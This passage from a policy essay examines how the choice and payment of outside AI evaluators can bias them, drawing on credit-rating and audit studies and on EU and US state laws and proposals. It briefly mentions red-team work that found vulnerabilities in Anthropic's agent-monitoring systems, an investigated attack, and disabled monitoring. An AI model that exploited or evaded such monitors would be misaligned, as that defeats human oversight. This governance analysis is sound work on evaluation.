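The comparison with Moody's excludes anything that affected both agencies' ratings, such as a recession. S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the interest rate on a typical bond by about a tenth of a percentage point, saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

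S&P's ratings rose in 1974 only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, such as those likely to bring higher fees. If S&P had changed its methods that year for some unrelated reason, that pattern would be unlikely. This is some of the best evidence in any field that changing who pays can change the verdict. It does not prove that the earlier ratings were the accurate ones, since agencies paid by investors may have their own biases.

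Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found such a bias at Egan-Jones, a small agency that charges investors and tended to upgrade bonds that paid more interest. Many investors must hold more capital against bonds with low ratings. Like bond issuers, Egan-Jones's customers therefore wanted good ratings, but they wanted them for high-interest bonds, which they could then hold with less capital.

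Even so, Egan-Jones seems to have made S&P more careful. Han Xia reported in 2014 that after Egan-Jones began to rate a company, S&P's ratings of that company responded more to its credit risk and became more informative to investors. Xia attributes this to S&P's concern for its reputation. Egan-Jones may choose to cover companies whose risks are becoming easier to see, which would weaken the causal claim. If the claim holds, a second evaluator paid by someone else can be useful even if it isn't neutral, because it gives the first evaluator a reason to protect its reputation.

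A rater's ownership can matter as well as its fees. Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together held about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, found that Moody's was more generous than S&P towards companies in which those investors also had important stakes, and more so when the stakes were larger or had been held longer. A ban on developers owning AI evaluators would not cover an investor that owns part of both.

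Long relationships may be a bigger problem for raters than for auditors. In *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, Mählmann (2011) found that companies that had been with an agency longer got better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but did not default less often. Investors partly allowed for this by paying less for those companies' bonds. The finding seems to favour rotation, but the EU's 2013 rotation rule for raters has barely tested it. The rule covers only re-securitisations, which are securities built from other securitised debt. Few issuers were still making them after the financial crisis, and the EU banned most new ones from 2019.

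### How AI evaluation differs

PCAOB inspectors can find fault with an audit because detailed standards set out what evidence an auditor needs. AI evaluators have no agreed standard for how much elicitation they must do before concluding that a model can't help build a weapon. Brundage and colleagues, who want a body modelled on the PCAOB, describe standards for how developers and outside assessors work together as "nascent". At first, such a body could do little more than check whether evaluators had followed their own plans.

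Auditors also face lawsuits and prosecution. Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents, and the criminal case that followed put the firm, which had tens of thousands of employees, out of business. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. The law is less settled on whether AI evaluators are liable for clearing a dangerous model. Clear liability might make them more careful, but a small nonprofit could not pay for much harm and might stop testing.

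Rotation requires enough qualified firms, and even in accounting, large companies have few to choose from. Four firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the US stock market's value. In China, changing audit partners helped in provinces with weak legal institutions, which AI evaluation resembles, but it helped most in markets with far more competitors than AI evaluation has. New evaluators would also have a harder time learning the systems they assess. New audit firms in Italy did worse work for three years, whereas Transluce's first stay at OpenAI lasts six weeks. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend continuous assessment instead. A developer could keep the same organisation for several years while replacing its individual evaluators at different times, so that somebody always knew the systems.

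The hardest difference to overcome is that auditors' and credit raters' mistakes usually come to light. Companies go bankrupt and bonds default, which allowed Mählmann to show that generous ratings were not matched by fewer defaults. A wrongly cleared AI model may cause no visible harm because nobody misuses it, and its developer may replace it within months. If harm does occur, it could be too large to serve as a lesson. Researchers would have to find such mistakes by retesting cleared models after release.

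## Laws and proposals on who should appoint and pay AI evaluators

Most AI laws that mention outside evaluators let the developer choose and pay them, just as Gujarat's factories chose and paid their auditors before the experiment. The main exception is the European Union, where the European Commission can sometimes appoint evaluators itself. In the United States, only Illinois has made regular outside audits compulsory, starting in 2028.

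### What current laws require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing and following a code of practice. The code's main rule on outsiders, quoted by Charnock and colleagues in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, is that signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations".

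The code allows two exceptions. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed. It is also exempt if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A developer could qualify for the second exception by offering bad terms, since few good evaluators would accept five days of testing and a strict non-disclosure agreement.

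Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so if the developer's information is insufficient or a serious risk needs investigating. It can fine a developer that refuses access. The developer does not choose the evaluator, but this power is for investigating particular cases rather than routinely testing every model before release.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. For each new model, they must also report how involved outside evaluators were, though they can report that they used none. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires the same frameworks and reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

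Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the first version of New York's law required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted report, but the amended law dropped this. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the change to negotiations with "heavy industry influence". Illinois kept a similar requirement even though technology companies, not including Anthropic and OpenAI, lobbied against it.

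In September 2026 California passed two laws on AI evaluators, neither of which requires developers to hire one. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations", private bodies that assess AI systems. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered people from carrying out certain audits, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

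| Law or code | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | What the developer or evaluator must report | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Developer | Not specified | Full report to the Commission's AI Office, and a public summary where the risks require one | European Commission, under the AI Act |
| California SB 53 | Developer, if it wants one | Not specified | How far outside evaluators were involved | Attorney general |
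| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Developer, if it wants one | Not specified | How far outside evaluators were involved | Attorney general and a new state office |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Developer | Developer | Public summary and redacted audit report | Attorney general |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Developer, if it wants one | Not specified | Yearly report from each designated organisation to the state | Government Operations Agency |

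International promises are weaker still. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate", but The Next Web reported that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

### The audits that start in Illinois in 2028

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must hire an outside auditor every year. The developer and auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes.

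The act doesn't define "financial interest" or expressly stop an auditor from selling the developer other services. A consulting firm that earns far more from advising a developer than from auditing it might therefore qualify as its auditor. After Enron, Congress restricted the other services that company auditors can sell to the companies they audit.

Auditors will check whether the developer followed its own safety framework, but they don't have to test a model. The framework must cover ten topics, including danger thresholds, and the developer decides what to promise on each. If it promises only to "test new models for biological risks", a one-day test with weak prompts might count as keeping that promise, so even an honest auditor could tell the public little about the danger.

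The developer also redacts the report before publishing it. It may remove trade secrets and information that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must generally describe and justify what it removed. These grounds are narrower than those Anthropic had for METR's November report, from which it could remove any "non-public information". However, the developer only has to send the state the redacted version, so the attorney general may have to decide whether to sue without seeing the most important evidence.

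The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. A damaging report would probably worry most developers more than the fine.

The act protects safety staff who tell the state, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a serious danger, but it doesn't list the auditor among those recipients. An employee who tells the auditor about a disabled monitoring system might therefore have less protection than one who tells the attorney general, even though the law depends on auditors to find such problems. The dismissals at OpenAI suggest that this gap could matter.

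### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to examine a developer's safety and security as a whole, including its internal use of AI. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show readers how much an auditor was able to check. Level 1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and look at risks across the whole company. At level 4, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

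Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for leading models in general and, soon, level 2 for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

Such labels would help readers judge a clean report. In the invented example at the start, readers would know whether the remaining chance of danger was 3% or 13%.

However, an audit's level describes how much the auditor could see and doesn't show whether the auditor wanted to please the company. A developer could choose the most lenient of several firms able to carry out a level 2 audit, and the report would still be labelled level 2. Brundage and colleagues also call for disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They think there is an urgent need to explore ways of paying auditors that make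 them less dependent on the developer.

There is no measured evidence from other fields on whether the levels themselves work. The proposal also includes a public body that inspects the auditors, which has better support because inspections of company auditors seem to have improved their work.

### Evaluators who stay all year

Charnock and colleagues mainly aim to give evaluators better access. They recommend that embedded evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar safety work, and that a developer give a specific reason whenever it refuses a request. Evaluators would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could redact sensitive information under narrow rules, and evaluators would say whether the redactions mattered to their conclusions. Unresolved concerns would go to the board and, eventually, to a government body.

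Some direct evidence suggests that this kind of access is useful. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but they couldn't question the model involved. Neither case shows whether insiders judge a company more or less leniently than outsiders would.

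Under these recommendations, the developer still invites the evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues object that embedding evaluators on developers' terms encourages a narrow view of what evaluation is for. Hospitals and schools that use AI need to know how it performs in their own work, and an evaluator inside OpenAI may never look into that.

A permanent team would also have more time to befriend the developer's staff. Charnock and colleagues point to on-site inspection in nuclear power, banking and meat production. Those examples show that companies can operate with inspectors on site, but not that the inspectors stay impartial. Credit rating agencies gave companies more generous ratings the longer they had worked together.

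### Licensed verifiers and shopping around

Another proposal would have the government license private organisations to verify that AI systems are safe enough. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets" and Dean Ball's "private governance", which the nonprofit Fathom turned into model legislation. The government would decide what outcome it wants, and competing verifiers would work out how to check for it. Supporters argue that private experts understand the technology better than legislators do and can update their methods faster.

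Several US laws and bills use some version of this approach. Connecticut has a pilot scheme for up to five verifiers. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to have licensed verifiers assess them every six months.

The Institute for Law & AI objects that in these schemes the developer would typically choose and pay the verifier. Verifiers would then compete to offer whatever developers want, which may be speed and leniency, as happened with mortgage ratings before 2008.

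Suppose five honest, properly licensed verifiers each wrongly clear a dangerous model 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If a developer can try all five in secret and publish one clean report, the chance that at least one clears a dangerous model is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With the other numbers unchanged from the full-access example, the chance that a model with a clean report is dangerous rises from about 3% to about 9%.

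Licensing has also failed under similar conditions. In Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who filed false reports even though they could lose their licences.

Requiring developers to disclose every verifier they approached would be a partial remedy. It would expose a developer that hid a bad report, but not one that knew from the start which verifier was the most lenient. Under a similar rule, US listed companies already have to announce a change of auditor and any recent disagreement with the old one.

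Legal rewards for passing verification can give developers a further reason to look for an easy verifier. An early draft of California's SB 813 would have made courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). California dropped this presumption, which was probably wise. Companies that pass verification in Connecticut's pilot can still use it to support their defence in court.

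The Business Software Alliance (2026), an industry group whose members include OpenAI, also criticized an August draft of California's law because it set few minimum qualifications for verifiers and did not require proof that their methods work. OpenAI itself supported the law. The alliance would prefer companies to assess their own systems, which would worsen the conflict of interest, but it is right that a government label can make a weak evaluator look trustworthy.

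### Insurance

The Institute for Law & AI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. Unlike an auditor, an insurer that underestimates a danger may have to pay for the damage, so it has a reason to hire evaluators who find problems and to charge careless developers more.

This seems promising for harms that happen fairly often, such as AI agents damaging customers' data, because insurers could learn from the claims and adjust their prices. It works much less well for rare disasters.

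First, nobody knows how likely AI disasters are. On a policy that pays up to $1 billion, the insurer's expected loss is $10 million a year if the annual chance of a disaster is 1 in 100, and $100,000 if it is 1 in 10,000. With no past claims to go by, two sensible insurers could disagree that widely. A developer would buy from the more optimistic one, so developers would shop for optimistic insurers instead of lenient evaluators.

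Second, the insurer bears only part of the harm. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. A $5 million evaluation would show the developer how to halve that chance. This would reduce the expected harm to the public by $50 million a year, but an insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion would save only $500,000 a year, so it would not pay for the evaluation. Even if a government promised to cover the larger losses, the insurer would still have no reason to prevent them.

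An insurer's evaluators might also report only to the insurer, so the public would learn only that the company was insured. The fact that bond ratings changed depending on who paid for them doesn't show that insurers would judge AI dangers well. Brundage and colleagues treat insurance as a support for audits, and want governments to decide which AI risks insurers may exclude from ordinary policies.

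### Government evaluators

A government could employ the evaluators itself. They would not depend on developers for pay or future contracts, and they could share secret findings about weapons with officials who can act on them. But public funding alone doesn't guarantee enough access, as the UK AI Security Institute's short time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed. The government would also need a legal right to examine the model and the records, with enough time to do so.

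A legal right to see companies' test results has worked for the US drug regulator, the FDA. Turner and colleagues used its files on failed antidepressant trials to correct the published record. A similar law would let AI evaluators see every internal test for a given danger, including those with results unfavorable to the developer.

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviews, an arrangement that Kalkar and colleagues offer as a model for AI. The comparison has limits because the companies still design, run and pay for most of the trials that the FDA reviews, and so decide much of what evidence exists.

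Governments may also want their own country's developers to beat foreign competitors, or want a model for military use, and a new administration can replace the people in charge. Kalkar and colleagues also mention salary caps, which make it hard for governments to compete with developers for staff. These are reasons to have a second evaluator outside government, but not good reasons to leave the government without access.

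### A common fund

Kalkar and colleagues would make developers pay into a fund without letting them choose who receives the money. One public or nonprofit body would decide which evaluators are qualified, and a separately governed administrator would collect the fees and assign the work. Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan with the question, methods and evidence they need, and a committee would choose among them. A developer could object to an evaluator for a documented conflict or a missing qualification, but not because it preferred someone else.

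Evaluators would be paid for finishing the agreed stages of the work. They would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures, so the scheme would not encourage leniency or false alarms. An arbitrator could order the developer to provide important information it had withheld. The evaluator could also report that the evidence was insufficient, so a developer could not pass by withholding information.

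Other organisations have already separated funding from control to some extent. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets money from the US government and vehicle makers, and uses independent committees to oversee and review its research. Meta put an initial $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. The board still depends on Meta for later payments, which is why Kalkar and colleagues want a compulsory fee.

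This proposal has the closest experimental support of any, since central payment was part of the package that made Gujarat's auditors more truthful. But the package also included random assignment and repeat checks. A committee that picks the best bid could favour well-connected evaluators or those the government likes. It would be safer for the committee to decide which evaluators are qualified and then choose among them at random.

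Speed is a serious practical difficulty. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading developers release a new model about every two months on average, so a round of bidding for every model could take longer than the evaluation. The administrator could instead assign an evaluator to each developer for two or three years.

The Illinois law already makes large developers share the state's cost of administering it. In principle, the state could collect a fee for the audits in the same way and appoint the auditors itself. The fee would be small for companies of this size, so they would probably object mainly to no longer choosing their own auditors.

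### Strict rules and a shortage of experts

All of these schemes need people who understand advanced AI and don't depend on its developers, and there are few such people. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of evaluators who overlap heavily with developers' staff, share friends with them and have similar ideas about which dangers matter. A rule barring anyone who has worked for a developer, collaborated with one or hopes to join one might leave few people able to do the job.

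That argument is strong against a blanket ban but weak against a ban on holding shares in the developer or giving it paid advice. An evaluator who spent five years at Anthropic can sell her shares before she starts, but she can't forget her time there, which may be why she knows where to look. Kalkar and colleagues would exclude anyone who holds direct shares in the company, or whose close family does, and would stop evaluators from selling the company advice on fixing the problems they find.

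The drug trials give some reason to care about personal ties as well as funding, but nobody has measured how much less accurate AI evaluations would be if they excluded developers' former staff. Teams that combine former staff with someone from outside the field, such as a microbiologist or a bank's security engineer, seem a sensible compromise if the outsider is free to publish a dissent.

Kalkar and colleagues all work for the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and some of Brundage's co-authors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce. People like them would get more work if governments adopted their proposals. The proposals may still be right, but legislators should also consult people who would gain nothing from them.

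### Protecting researchers

Researchers can avoid the problem of who appoints them by testing a public model uninvited. But the company may close their accounts or threaten to sue, because tests for dangerous behaviour often break its terms of use. Brundage and colleagues propose a legal "safe harbour" for researchers who act in good faith and follow accepted practices. Without these conditions, a criminal could describe an attack as research.

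The EU code requires signatories to give enough independent evaluators free access, after release, to the model's most capable version, its reasoning and a version with the fewest protections. Signatories may not retaliate against these evaluators for testing or publishing, provided the evaluators follow certain rules. Normally, signatories can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. These terms are much better than contracts that let a developer withhold approval, and they give evaluators access that ordinary customers lack. Developers still select the evaluators, but they have to publish their selection criteria.

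A US discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This would stop a developer from suing over an honest but unfavourable report, but might also stop victims from suing a verifier that carelessly cleared a dangerous model. A better law would block only the first kind of lawsuit.

### Which channels of bias each proposal would close

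| Proposal | Would close or narrow | Would leave open | Measured evidence from other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit, as in Illinois | Access to records, payment tied to results | Choice of auditor, weak promises, redaction | Similar rules failed in Gujarat |
| Assurance levels | Hidden limits on access | Choice and payment | None for the levels |
| Continuous embedded evaluation | Access, time, questions nobody knew to ask | Choice of evaluator, sympathy with staff | None in favour, and long relationships went with kinder credit ratings |
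| Licensed verifiers | Unqualified evaluators | Shopping and payment | Licensing alone failed in Gujarat |
| Compulsory insurance | The evaluator's reason to reassure | Rare disasters, secrecy, choice of insurer | Who pays affected bond ratings, but nothing on insurers |
| Government evaluators with legal powers | Payment, access, hidden results | Political pressure, shortage of skill | FDA files exposed selective publication |
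| Common fund | Choice and payment | The administrator's own bias, and access unless the law requires it | Gujarat, as part of a package |
| Safe harbour | Fear of lawsuits, blocked publication | Access to unreleased models | None |

None of these proposals guarantees that evaluators will elicit a model's abilities well. An evaluator chosen by lottery and paid from a public fund could still use weak prompts and miss a dangerous ability, and would have less reason than an insurer to worry about it. The evaluator would also be free to choose the comparator, unless somebody checks its plan before testing begins.

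Kalkar and colleagues would reserve part of their fund for repeating tests, and neither the developer nor the first evaluator could veto its use. A government could adopt this part of the proposal first, while developers still choose their own evaluators. A small levy would fund a second team to retest a random sample of cleared models. That team would have legal access to the exact versions the first team tested.
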